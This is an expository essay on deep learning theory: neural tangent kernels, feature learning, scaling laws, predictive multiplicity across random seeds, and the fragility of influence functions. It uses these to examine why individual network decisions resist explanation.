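A generalization bound can use the fact that a trained network is compressible, but it cannot explain why training produced a compressible network. Explaining that requires following the weights from their random starting values to their final ones, which researchers can now do exactly for some simplified networks. Their theories mainly address the training question. But the weights also determine what a network computes, so a theory that predicted them in enough detail would help with the computation and decision questions too.

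### Networks so wide that the weights barely move

The width of a layer is the number of units in it. Suppose a wide network has a million weights with a typical size of 1, and a small change to any one of them changes the output by about 0.001 times as much. If every weight moves by 0.001 in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 1. Each weight has changed by only 0.1%, and in a wider network it would change even less for the same rise in output.

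Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, worked out what happens as a network's width grows without limit. For a network with one output and a squared loss, the derivation has four steps.

1. Replace the network by a straight-line approximation around its starting weights θ₀:

   f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f is the list of slopes of the output with respect to each weight. The approximation is good as long as the weights stay close enough to θ₀ that the slopes hardly change. It is a model that is linear in the weights, with the slopes as its features, but still nonlinear in the photograph x.

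2. Take one step of gradient descent. It changes the weights by

   −η × the sum over training examples of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ; θ₀)

   where yᵢ is the correct output for xᵢ.

3. Put this change into the approximation. The output for any input x, including a new one, changes by

   −η × the sum over training examples of K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

   with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀). This K is the neural tangent kernel. It is large when the same changes to the weights would move the outputs for x and x′ in the same direction.

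4. Repeat until every training error is zero. Averaged over random starting weights, the final prediction is

   f(x) = a₁y₁ + … + aₙyₙ, where (a₁, …, aₙ) = (K(x, x₁), …, K(x, xₙ)) M⁻¹

   and M is the table of kernel values for all pairs of training examples.

Each prediction is therefore a weighted sum of the training labels. Suppose two training photographs each have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and 0.5 with each other. A new photograph has a kernel value of 0.8 with the first and 0.6 with the second. The formula gives the weights a₁ = 0.67 and a₂ = 0.27. If the first photograph shows a ship (labelled 1) and the second does not (labelled −1), the new one scores 0.67 − 0.27 = 0.4, which counts as "ship".

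In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) measured how far the weights move during training. They trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 handwritten digits for 131,072 steps. The relative change in the weights shrank in proportion to 1/width between hidden layers and 1/√width in the first and last layers. They also report that the linear model closely matched the predictions of networks of practical size, including a Wide ResNet.

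The limit also gives an answer to Breiman's question about poor local minima. The squared loss is a complicated function of the weights but a simple bowl as a function of the outputs. Gradient descent reaches the bottom of the bowl if no training input's slopes are a weighted sum of the other inputs' slopes. Jacot and colleagues proved that this condition holds for distinct inputs of equal length and a large family of nonlinear rules. They also showed that training removes different parts of the error at different speeds. A part with kernel eigenvalue λ shrinks like e^(−λt), where t is training time, so at t = 5, 0.7% of a part with λ = 1 remains, compared with 95% of one with λ = 0.01. If the slow parts are mostly noise, stopping early keeps the network from fitting them.

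In this limit, step 5 of the argument is false, because the network has more weights than any real one, yet a formula describes its training and each of its predictions. Some data attribution methods, which estimate how much each training example contributed to an output, build on this formula. But the formula would not show whether the network relied on the grey hull or on the water around it.

### Features that never change

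The theory is exact in the infinite-width limit because training barely changes how each hidden unit responds to a given input. Many tiny changes add up to a new output, but no unit detects anything it did not detect before training.

The kernel depends only on the network's depth, its nonlinear rule and the spread of its starting weights. It would be the same whether the training data were X-rays or photos of ships, and whether the labels were true or random. Before training, the choice of architecture fixes which inputs the network treats as similar.

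Unlike linearized networks, real networks learn features. Simon and colleagues note that predictions based on linearized networks often overestimate how many examples a task requires. Other researchers have proved that, for some artificial tasks in which only a few directions in the input matter, a network that learns features needs fewer examples than any kernel method because it can discover those directions.

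Fine-tuning of language models may be an exception. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that it takes place close to the linear regime. But even a perfect linear theory of fine-tuning would assume the features learned in pretraining rather than explain them.

### Wide networks that do learn features

The usual scaling of the last layer's weights, rather than infinite width itself, prevents feature learning. In a simplified example, the last hidden layer has 10,000 units with values of about 1, and the output weights are fixed. Under the usual scaling these weights are about 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so the output rises by 1 if every unit's value moves by 0.01 in the right direction. If the output weights are 1/10,000 instead, every value has to move by about 1, which is as large as the value itself. This required change stays as large at any width, so the hidden features have to change.

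The *maximal update parameterization* extends this idea to networks of any depth. It is a set of rules for how the starting weights and learning rates should depend on width. Simon and colleagues report that every scaling that keeps training stable and nontrivial leads to either a "lazy" limit, where the features stay fixed, or a "rich" limit, where they change.

An experiment first done by Chizat and colleagues in 2019 illustrates the difference. A "student" network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate a "teacher" with three hidden units, on inputs with two coordinates. When the researchers multiplied the student's output by 0.1, its first-layer weights grew and lined up with the teacher's three directions. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell. Someone inspecting the weights could find the three directions in the first student, but little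 more than the random starting values in the second. How much one can learn from a network's weights may therefore depend on a scaling factor chosen before training.

The theory of the rich limit helps developers choose learning rates for large networks. Under the usual scaling, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so developers would have to search for it again at every size. An experiment with transformers of several widths showed that it stays nearly constant under the maximal update parameterization, so developers can find a good learning rate on a small model and use it for a large one. The mathematics covers only infinite width, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully explain how well this works at the widths people use.

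This is a successful prediction about training, but it reveals little about the finished network. The theory guarantees that the features change, but the resulting features depend on the data, and researchers can calculate them only for simple artificial tasks.

### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network has several layers of weights but no nonlinear function between them. It can compute only linear functions, so it would make a poor image classifier. Its training is still interesting because weights in different layers multiply one another.

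The smallest example has two weights and computes w₂w₁x, and the correct output is s × x. For inputs of typical size 1, the loss is ½(s − w₁w₂)². Gradient descent with very small steps changes w₁ at the rate w₂(s − w₁w₂) and w₂ at the rate w₁(s − w₁w₂). If the two weights start out equal, their product u = w₁w₂ grows at the rate

2u(s − u)

At first u grows slowly because it is small, and it grows faster when s is large. Suppose a task has two separate components, with s = 4 and s = 1, and u starts at 0.001 for both. The first is half learned at t = 1.04, when the second has reached less than 1% of its final value. The second is half learned at t = 3.45. With a single layer of weights, both would be half learned at about t = 0.69.

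Saxe and colleagues solved the general case in 2014, for suitable starting weights and uncorrelated inputs. Larger deep linear networks also learn the components of a task one after another, starting with the strongest. Simon and colleagues report similar behaviour in nonlinear networks, which often learn simpler functions before more complex ones. More layers and smaller starting weights strengthen the effect. Weights built from a few strong components take few numbers to write down, so learning in this order may partly explain why trained networks are compressible.

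The two-weight example also shows how training selects one of many equivalent networks. The squares w₁² and w₂² grow at the same rate, so their difference never changes. For s = 4, a network that starts with equal weights ends with 2 and 2. One whose squares start 15 apart ends with 4 and 1, since 16 − 1 = 15. Both networks multiply their input by 4, and the theory predicts which weights each will have.

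Later work found similar conserved quantities in nonlinear networks. They arise wherever one can change the weights without changing the output, for example by rescaling the weights into and out of a unit. Stochastic gradient descent preserves them only approximately because it uses small batches and finite steps. These quantities limit where the weights can go, but the weights of a large network can still vary in very many ways within those limits.

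### Empirical laws and the comparison with Kepler

Some regularities in trained networks came from measurement, with the theory following later or still missing. One of them concerns the first layer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed the *neural feature ansatz* in 2024, which Simon and colleagues state as

W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ average over inputs of ∇ₓf ∇ₓfᵀ

The matrix W₁ contains the trained first-layer weights, and ∇ₓf lists the slopes of the output, which measure how fast it changes with each input number. The right-hand side is the average gradient outer product, a table of the average product of the slopes for each pair of input numbers. If the output is the difference between two neighbouring pixels, its slopes are 1 and −1, and the table's rows are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). According to the ansatz, the first layer should then give the two pixels equally large weights with opposite signs, so it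 responds to an edge between them.

The rule is inexact, but it often predicts the strongest directions in the first layer very well, and similar rules hold for deeper layers. It describes what a real network has learned more closely than the tangent kernel does. Researchers have only partly explained why it holds. It doesn't determine what any particular unit does, because many different first layers have the same W₁ᵀW₁. The slopes on the right-hand side come from the trained network, so the rule relates two properties of a finished network without predicting either from the data alone.

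The test loss of a large model falls roughly as a power of the number of weights, the amount of data and the computation used. These relationships are called scaling laws. For language models, the exponents for weights and data are below 0.1, so doubling the amount of data reduces the loss by less than 7%. Simon and colleagues report that no framework can yet reliably predict these exponents in realistic settings.

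Physicists at Harvard have derived such laws in simpler models. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, studied ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay, and related models with random features. The strength of the weight decay is called the ridge. They showed that a model trained on limited data predicts, on average, as if it had unlimited data and a larger ridge, κ. If there is no weight decay and there are more weights than examples, κ is the solution of

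v₁/(v₁ + κ) + v₂/(v₂ + κ) + … = n

where v₁, v₂ and so on are the variances of the features along independent directions and n is the number of training examples. The left-hand side has the same form as the effective dimension that Maddox and colleagues revived. In the earlier case of benign overfitting, with one strong feature, 10,000 weak ones and 100 examples, the solution is κ = 0.01. A ridge of that size shrinks the strong signal by about 1%, exactly as the minimum-norm fit did. The surplus features therefore act like weight decay that nobody added.

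When the paper appeared in a physics journal in 2026, Europa Press reported Atanasov's point that Newton's law of gravity came after the discovery of a scaling law relating the planets' orbital periods to the radii of their orbits. Kepler found that law without knowing its cause, and deep learning may be in a similar phase, with scaling laws but no theory that explains them. Pehlevan suggested that the mechanism in the linear model might explain why large networks avoid overfitting. Atanasov and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, where they expect their mathematical assumptions to break down once a network learns features.

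The comparison with Kepler may overstate how much scaling laws describe. Kepler's laws describe the orbit of each planet, whereas a scaling law describes only the average loss over a large amount of data.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues, who include Atanasov and Jacot, also mention Kepler. They believe that results like these are the beginnings of a single theory, learning mechanics, and offer five lines of evidence:

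- researchers can solve some simplified cases exactly, such as deep linear networks;
- limits such as infinite width reveal behaviour that also occurs in finite networks;
- simple empirical laws describe important overall quantities, such as the test loss;
- researchers can separate the effects of hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, as they did with width and learning rate;
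- different systems behave alike, as when two image generators with different architectures produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

The evidence is strongest where it includes a number that anyone can check, such as the sharpness of the loss, which is its curvature in the steepest direction. When researchers train a typical network on all the examples at once, the sharpness rises until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays near that value. For a learning rate of 0.01, this is 200. In a direction with curvature λ, one step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so if λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. Later work explained that training usually doesn't diverge at this point because the growing oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions.

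The sharpness is one number for the whole network, which is typical of learning mechanics. Since the obstacle is complexity and every weight can be inspected, Simon and colleagues want to leave out most of the detail. They write that a map at the full resolution of the world would be as big as the world and of little use. So even if learning mechanics succeeds completely, it will not describe each of the small Inception network's 1,649,402 weights.

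Simon and colleagues leave the mechanisms inside a particular network to mechanistic interpretability. Learning mechanics could help test what interpretability researchers usually assume, for example that a feature corresponds to a direction in the network's internal values, or that only a few features are active for any one input. It could also explain how a mechanism forms during training. In return, interpretability supplies concrete findings for the theory to explain. An important gap in this plan is that a feature has no accepted mathematical definition, and they list finding one among their open problems. They also concede that their theory will be "too low-level to answer important questions of semantic meaning on its own". As they point out, nobody can write a formula that tells dogs from cats by their pixels, which is why people turned to deep learning.

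Simon and colleagues also respond to several objections. One is that decades of work have not produced a theory. They reply that today's networks offer far more to measure, that more people are working on the problem and that other sciences also took decades. Another is that large language models are too complex for any theory built from first principles. They agree that such a theory will take a long time, but think that theories of individual parts are already useful, and the transfer of learning rates supports this view. Some critics say that researchers need a theory of data instead, and Simon and colleagues reply that researchers need both. Others say that AI systems will understand themselves before people do. Simon and colleagues expect the main advances to come from scientists working with AI, and argue that human oversight requires a theory that people can follow.

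These are reasonable answers to the claim that a theory of training is impossible. They do not show that such a theory would explain individual decisions, and Simon and colleagues do not claim that it would.

### What is left between the first layer and the last

The theories come closest to describing a network's internal structure in its first and last hidden layers. The neural feature ansatz describes the first, and a pattern called *neural collapse* describes the last. Papyan and colleagues reported in 2020 that, near the end of training, a classifier's last-hidden-layer values for each class cluster tightly around the class average, and these averages are all equally far apart. Later work showed that this arrangement minimizes the usual classification loss when there is a little weight decay.

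If the CIFAR-10 classifier follows this pattern, its last hidden layer represents the training photographs as ten tight clusters, and a new photograph that it confidently labels "ship" probably lies near the ship cluster. One can predict this without examining the weights. But a network that recognizes ships by their hulls could have the same ten clusters as one that recognizes them by the open water around them. The two networks would differ in their earlier layers, where current theory describes some overall statistics but not what the units respond to.

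## Why does good average performance not explain a single decision?

Two CIFAR-10 classifiers can have the same test error even if one recognizes ships by their hulls and the other by the water around them. Even a theory that predicted test error perfectly wouldn't explain single decisions, because an error rate is an average and doesn't show how a classifier reached any one of them. This is a problem for step 5 of the argument, which gives the lack of such a theory as the reason why nobody can explain a single decision.

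The small Inception network mislabels 1,425 of the 10,000 test photographs. Changing only its answer for the grey ship would move the error rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, far less than the test's margin of error of 0.7 points. A guarantee such as a compression bound only puts an upper limit on the average error rate, so it is compatible with both "ship" and "aeroplane".

A good average can also hide failure on a whole group of cases. Suppose 2% of all photographs show ships in fog, and a network gets every one of them wrong. Its overall error can still be 5% if it gets about 3.1% of the rest wrong. Dziugaite warned in Communications of the ACM that a model with good overall accuracy can fail on small groups, as when a face recognition model fails on people with dark skin. She had described held-out accuracy as precise but said it explains almost nothing. In her view, general theories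 ignore the details of the data and cannot explain deep learning in practice. She thinks a satisfactory theory of generalization has to lie somewhere between such theories and held-out accuracy.

### How far equally accurate classifiers can disagree

Suppose two classifiers each get 500 of 10,000 cases wrong, an error rate of 5%. They can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 1,000 cases, or 10%. They reach this limit if they have no errors in common, and they never disagree if they make exactly the same errors. With two possible answers and independent errors, they disagree on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of cases. Both error rates are 5% in all three situations, and they don't indicate which cases are in dispute or which classifier is right about them.

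*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives a small example that reaches the limit. It has 100 training examples, 25 for each of four possible inputs, and four linear classifiers.

| Input | Correct label | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C | Classifier D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | − | − | − | − | + |
| (0, 1) | + | + | + | − | + |
| (1, 0) | + | + | − | + | + |
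| (1, 1) | − | + | − | − | − |

Each of the four classifiers mislabels 25 of the 100 examples, and no linear classifier does better. Any two of them disagree on 50 examples, twice as many as either one gets wrong. For every example, one of the four gives the wrong label, so the choice of classifier affects all 100.

Predictive multiplicity is the existence of equally accurate, or almost equally accurate, models that decide some individual cases differently. Marx and colleagues measure it in two ways. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that could change if one replaced the chosen model with a single competitor. *Ambiguity* is the share of cases for which at least one competitor gives a different answer. In the example, they are 50% and 100%. If the chosen model has an error rate R, and competitors may be worse by up to ε, then

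discrepancy ≤ 2R + ε

They applied both measures to eight datasets on crime and rearrest in the United States, including the best known, COMPAS, which comes from an investigation by the news organization ProPublica. They first found the linear classifier with the lowest training error for predicting whether a person would be rearrested. Then, for each person in the training data, they searched for the most accurate linear classifier that gave that person the opposite prediction. If its error was at most one percentage point higher than the first classifier's, the person's prediction counted as ambiguous.

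On COMPAS, 44% of people had an ambiguous prediction, and switching to a single competing model could change 17% of the predictions. For one person whom the first model expected to be rearrested, another model with the same training and test error predicted the opposite. Across the eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. It also differed between groups in a related dataset on violent crime, where it was 72.9% for African-Americans and 37.2% for white people.

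These rearrest models are not overparameterized, since the COMPAS data have 18 features and the training set contains more than 200 people per feature. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) says that multiplicity often stems from overparameterization or underspecification, but these models show that it can be severe without overparameterization. They are also wrong about a third of the time, so they can disagree about many more people than models with a 5% error rate could.

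One can explain a linear model's decision even when other models are just as accurate. To find out why a model with 18 features flagged a person, one can multiply that person's features by their weights and add up the results. The sum completely explains this model's answer, but not why the person faced this model rather than another equally accurate one.

The same definitions must change before they can apply to large networks. Marx and colleagues count conflicting predictions on the training data. Networks that fit every training example make the same predictions there, so the discrepancy between them is zero even though they disagree on new inputs.

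### Networks that differ only in their random seed

A random seed is the number from which a program generates all its random choices, such as a network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Developers usually pick it arbitrarily. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the seed. Their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On average, two copies classified 16% of the test images differently.

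D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data. They consider this unavoidable when a model has more weights than examples, but their simplest case has only two adjustable numbers. It is a standard model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate

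β − 1/D

so early data determine only this difference. If it is 0.2 per day, the values could be β = 0.3 and D = 10, or β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both fit the early data equally well. But the first pair leads to a peak at which about 30% of the population is infected at once, and the second to a peak of under 5%. A forecast made with one of these pairs depends on the point from which the search for β and D happened to start.

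In the image experiment, changing the test images revealed hidden differences between the copies. The standard deviation of accuracy across copies was 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the test images, compared with 0.1 on the originals. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. On the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet, two copies disagreed on 24.5% of the ordinary test images and 50.9% of the ObjectNet images. A classifier for diabetic eye disease showed a similar pattern. Ten versions differed only in the starting weights for fine-tuning, and their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test.

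Models with nearly the same accuracy can also rely on different properties of their inputs. In another experiment, the researchers pretrained BERT, an early language model, five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs. Each model then rated how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. If a model ignores gender, the two ratings for a profession should be equal on average. The correlation between the difference in ratings and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. So some models relied on gender stereotypes much more than others, and the ordinary test did not show which ones.

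Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, confirmed an earlier finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit in the starting weights can produce as much variation between two networks as changing the whole seed, although he found that this depends on how long the networks train. For some photographs, whether a network assigns the label "ship" may therefore depend partly on one bit that is unrelated to what the photograph shows.

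### Same decision, different explanation

Two models can also agree on a case for different reasons. Suppose a lender has data in which income and savings, measured on suitable scales, are nearly always equal. One model computes a score of 3 × income − savings, and the other computes 3 × savings − income. An applicant with a value of 1 for both gets a score of 2 from each model. The applicant's savings lower the score in the first model but are the main reason it is high in the second. Each explanation is correct for its own model.

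Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, measured how often this happens. They used three datasets, one each on missed credit card payments, serious debt problems and car insurance claims. For each dataset, they chose the best type of model and its settings, then trained 100 copies with different seeds. They used Shapley values, which give each feature a positive or negative share of the score, to explain the predictions for 1,000 people. They counted two explanations as different if the three largest shares belonged to different features, or if any of the three had the opposite sign.

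Two copies gave different explanations for the same person 36% to 72% of the time, depending on the dataset and the version of the method. Most of these differences were not outright contradictions. The chance that one of the top three features changed sign was between 0.2% and 7.9%. This chance was much higher among the best 36 of 1,224 models with various designs and settings, reaching 46.6% in one case.

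In two of the three datasets, Brunet and colleagues found practically no relationship between how much an applicant's explanation varied across models and how much the prediction varied, as it does for borderline applicants. In the third, the relationship was only weak to moderate. A Shapley value depends on how the score would change if the features were different, and models that make the same prediction for an applicant can differ in how the score would change. For linear models, the researchers showed that contradictory explanations are more likely when features are strongly correlated, as income and savings are in the example above.

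Explanations that vary in this way can be correct. Brunet and colleagues point out that a faithful explanation ought to change when the model does. An applicant can still get a correct answer about why a particular model refused a loan. But if the applicant follows advice based on that answer and the lender retrains its model next month, the advice may no longer apply.

### Do more weights make decisions more arbitrary?

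There is some evidence that larger networks disagree less with one another, even if surplus weights leave more ways to fit the data. *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, 2022) compared the decision boundaries of networks from separate training runs, the places where the predicted class changes. Very narrow networks had boundaries that were much the same from run to run, and so did very wide ones. Near the interpolation threshold, the boundaries broke up into many small regions that other runs did not reproduce.

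The linear model with 100 examples and independent features, whose noise error peaked at the threshold, behaves similarly. Suppose someone trains it twice on the same inputs, each time with fresh random noise in the labels, and takes the minimum-norm fit. With 110 weights, the two predictions for a new input typically differ by 4.7 times the standard deviation of the noise. With 10,000 weights, they differ by only 0.14 times. However, the larger model recovers almost none of the signal, so its two versions would agree closely on predictions that are nearly useless.

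Jordan collected the most detailed figures on variation between runs by training the same small ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. The average test accuracy was 94.42%, and the best run was 1.4 points above the worst. Almost all of this difference was chance. When he split the test photographs in half, the networks that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. He estimated that accuracy on all future photographs varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.033 points.

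The networks performed nearly equally well on average but made different decisions on individual photographs. For example, 36.2% of them labeled one test photograph correctly, and 60.7% labeled another correctly. Whether a network got the first photograph right was almost independent of whether it got the second right. If the two were fully independent, 21.97% of the networks would have labeled both correctly, and 21.83% did.

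When the networks disagree, the share that choose a label roughly matches how often that label is correct. Among photographs that 30 to 40% of the networks label "cat", about 30 to 40% are cats. Jordan builds on earlier work by Jiang and others, who discovered this property and used it to explain why two training runs disagree about as often as one of them errs. With only two classes, for example, 90% of the photographs that 90% of the networks label "ship" are ships. Two randomly chosen networks give different answers on these photographs with a probability of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. One network is wrong if it rejects a real ship (0.9 × 0.1) or labels something else a ship (0.1 × 0.9), which also adds up to 18%. The two rates are equal at any other percentage too, so they match overall.

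According to this rule, two networks with an error rate of 5% would disagree on about 5% of cases, half the theoretical limit. The rule is only approximate, since the ResNet-50 copies had an error rate of 24.1% but disagreed on 16% of images. Still, it implies that extra weights should make decisions less arbitrary whenever they make a network more accurate. Consistent with this, D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger network, first trained on another, much bigger collection of images, and its copies had an error rate of 13.8% and disagreed on 6.4% of images. The extra weights may not be the reason for the lower disagreement, however, because all copies of the larger network started from the same pretrained weights.

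*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) contrasts this expectation with a theoretical argument by Black and colleagues, who link multiplicity to variance and predict more multiplicity when a developer gains accuracy by making the model more complex. Some evidence also supports their argument. Jordan did not vary the width of the network in his CIFAR-10 experiments, but he fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The standard deviation of true accuracy between runs was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for the larger. He attributes the larger figure to a known instability in fine-tuning that model. D'Amour and colleagues also analysed wide networks with random, untrained first layers. Two such networks had the same average error but computed very different functions, and a small shift in the inputs could triple the error of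 one while hardly affecting the other.

How arbitrary a decision is depends on the number of weights, but also on accuracy, the stability of training and how closely the new input resembles the training data. In Jordan's tests of ImageNet classifiers, true accuracy varied between runs by 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and by 0.257 points on sketches.

Developers can reduce the seed's effect by averaging. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) calls a method seed-stable if its prediction for each test input varies little enough between seeds. It proves that bagging, which trains many copies on random samples of the data and averages their predictions, can make any method with bounded outputs seed-stable. If a person's predicted risk has a standard deviation of 10 points between seeds, the average of 100 independent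 runs has a standard deviation of 1 point. A person whose average lies right at the cut-off could still get either decision. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) applies the same idea to explanations. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) proposes measures that auditors could use to check decision systems for multiplicity.

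Averaging the outputs of a hundred networks makes the outcome more predictable, which matters to the person concerned, but no easier to explain, because the decision now comes from all hundred networks instead of one.

### Understanding a model and understanding the world

Philosophers of science have debated whether researchers can use a network that nobody fully understands to understand a phenomenon. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Emily Sullivan (2022) argues that the main obstacle is a lack of evidence linking the model to the world, rather than the model's complexity. A network might predict a disease very well, but its predictions don't explain why people fall ill unless independent evidence connects the properties it uses to the disease. With that evidence, a scientist can learn from the network without following every weight.

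Accuracy cannot supply this evidence because of underspecification. The BERT models that relied heavily on gender scored about the same on the ordinary test as those that relied on it less. The researchers had to design a separate test to find out which models' predictions depended on a sentence's meaning in the right way.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022) that the lack of a theory of deep learning matters too. They accept Sullivan's claim for a weak sense of "understanding", in which a scientist can gain some understanding from a network that remains mysterious. But they argue that explaining a phenomenon with a network requires understanding the network itself, and that deep networks are not yet understood well enough for this.

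Räz and Beisbart's reply supports step 5 more directly than anything in Sullivan's account, but it concerns a different kind of explanation. They ask whether a network can explain the world, while the decision question is about what explains the network's output. The linear rearrest models show that an output can be explained without explaining the world, since anyone can work out why such a model flagged a person and still have no idea why people are rearrested.

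Florian Boge (2022), in *Two Dimensions of Opacity and the Deep Learning Predicament*, describes two ways a network can be opaque. People may not know how it learned, or what it learned. These correspond roughly to the training question and the computation question. Explaining why a network labelled the grey ship "ship" mainly requires knowing what it learned. There may be more than one good description of what it learned, since researchers sometimes find several circuits for the same behaviour.

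The photograph that 36.2% of Jordan's networks got right is an example of both kinds of opacity. Examining one of those networks may reveal which parts of the image led it to the correct label. But the reason it gets the photograph right when most of the others do not lies in its training, and the random seed is a large part of that reason.

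## Can a decision be traced to the input or the training data?

Someone who asks why the network labelled the grey ship "ship" may only need to know which training photographs led to the label, or which parts of the new photograph it depends on, rather than what each layer computes. Researchers have formulas for both, but surplus weights cause problems with each.

### Estimating the effect of one training photograph

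The direct way to measure what a training photograph contributed is to remove it, retrain the network and see how the result for the grey ship changes. Doing this for each CIFAR-10 photograph would take 50,000 training runs and would still miss joint effects. If two training photographs show nearly the same ship, the label may change only when both are removed. *Bergson* (2026), which describes a software library for this kind of analysis, points out that an exact solution would need a run for every possible subset of the data, or 2^50,000 runs in this case.

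Influence functions estimate the effect of a removal without any retraining. Koh and Liang brought them from statistics into deep learning in 2017. Suppose the weights minimize the average loss over n training examples, so that the slopes of the individual losses cancel out. Removing an example z takes away its share, g(z)/n, where g(z) lists the slopes of its loss with respect to each weight. The weights then have to move until the slopes cancel again. How far they move depends on the curvature of the loss, and the movement is H⁻¹g(z)/n, where H is the Hessian. The loss on a test case therefore changes by about

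(1/n) × g(test) · H⁻¹ g(z)

If this number is positive, the training example helped the network with the test case.

For example, take a model with a single weight, fitted to the labels 1, 2 and 6 with a squared loss. The best weight is their mean, 3. The slope for the label 6 is 3 − 6 = −3 and the curvature is 1, so the formula predicts that removing this label moves the weight by −3/3 = −1, to 2. The correct weight is 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2. With a thousand labels instead of three, the predicted movement would be within 0.1% of the correct one.

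### A curvature matrix without an inverse

This derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and curves upwards from it in every direction. Otherwise H has no inverse. When a network fits its training data almost perfectly, nearly all the curvature comes from how its scores for each training photograph depend on the weights. Each photograph has ten scores, but adding the same amount to all ten leaves the loss unchanged, so each photograph can add curvature in at most nine directions, and 50,000 photographs in at most 450,000. The small Inception network has 1,649,402 weights, so the loss is practically flat in at least 1,199,402 directions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the classical formula as undefined for modern overparameterized networks.

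Surplus weights cause flat directions, but even a small network has them, because one can rescale a unit's weights without changing the outputs. Weight decay removes flat directions by adding the same curvature to each.

Researchers usually get around the missing inverse by *damping*, which adds a small constant λ to the curvature inside the formula. With λ = 0.001, a direction with a curvature of 1 is hardly affected. In a direction with a curvature of 0.0001, the formula multiplies slopes by 909 instead of 10,000, and in a flat direction by 1,000 instead of infinity. The estimate therefore depends on the λ that researchers choose after training. If λ is much larger than all the curvatures, the formula only compares the slopes for the two photographs. This is especially likely near a perfect fit, because the curvature shrinks towards zero as the network becomes more certain of its training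 labels.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, checked such estimates against retraining. They used the rank correlation, which is 1 if the estimates and the retraining results rank the training examples in the same order of importance, and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. Their first network, trained on measurements of flowers, had one hidden layer of five units and was small enough to calculate H exactly. With weight decay, the correlation was 0.97. Without weight decay, H had no inverse, so they added damping, and the correlation was 0.508. In a similar experiment, widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

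For larger networks on CIFAR-10, they chose two test photographs per network and looked at the 40 training photographs with the highest estimated influence on each.

| Network | Test photograph with the highest loss, weight decay | Test photograph with a median loss, weight decay | Test photograph with the highest loss, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
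| VGG14 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Two test photographs per network are a small sample, and weight decay did not help consistently. Still, someone using the formula to explain a single ResNet-50 decision could easily get a list of training photographs in nearly random order.

On ImageNet the correlations were below 0.15, but the retraining results were themselves unreliable there. When Basu and colleagues trained the original network for two more passes without removing any images, its loss on one test image changed by 0.679. A change of that size can hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) also examines the metrics and procedures used for such checks.

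### What the damped formula does compute

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced most of the mismatch to three differences between the formula and retraining:

- a network retrained from new random weights can end up far away along the flat directions, whereas the formula starts from the weights the network already has;
- damping holds the weights close to their present values;
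- most networks stop training before they reach a minimum, so retraining also includes the effect of further training.

The errors in the approximation itself were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues found that the damped formula closely matches another quantity, the *proximal Bregman response*. This is the set of weights that minimizes

average change in the network's outputs − (1/n) × loss on z + (λ/2) × squared distance from the present weights

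For a squared loss, the change in an output is measured as half the squared difference between the new and old outputs. Other losses have their own measure, called a Bregman divergence. The formula therefore estimates how the existing network would change if someone made it worse on one training photograph while disturbing its other outputs and its weights as little as possible. Surplus weights cause no problem for this estimate, because the last term adds curvature in every direction.

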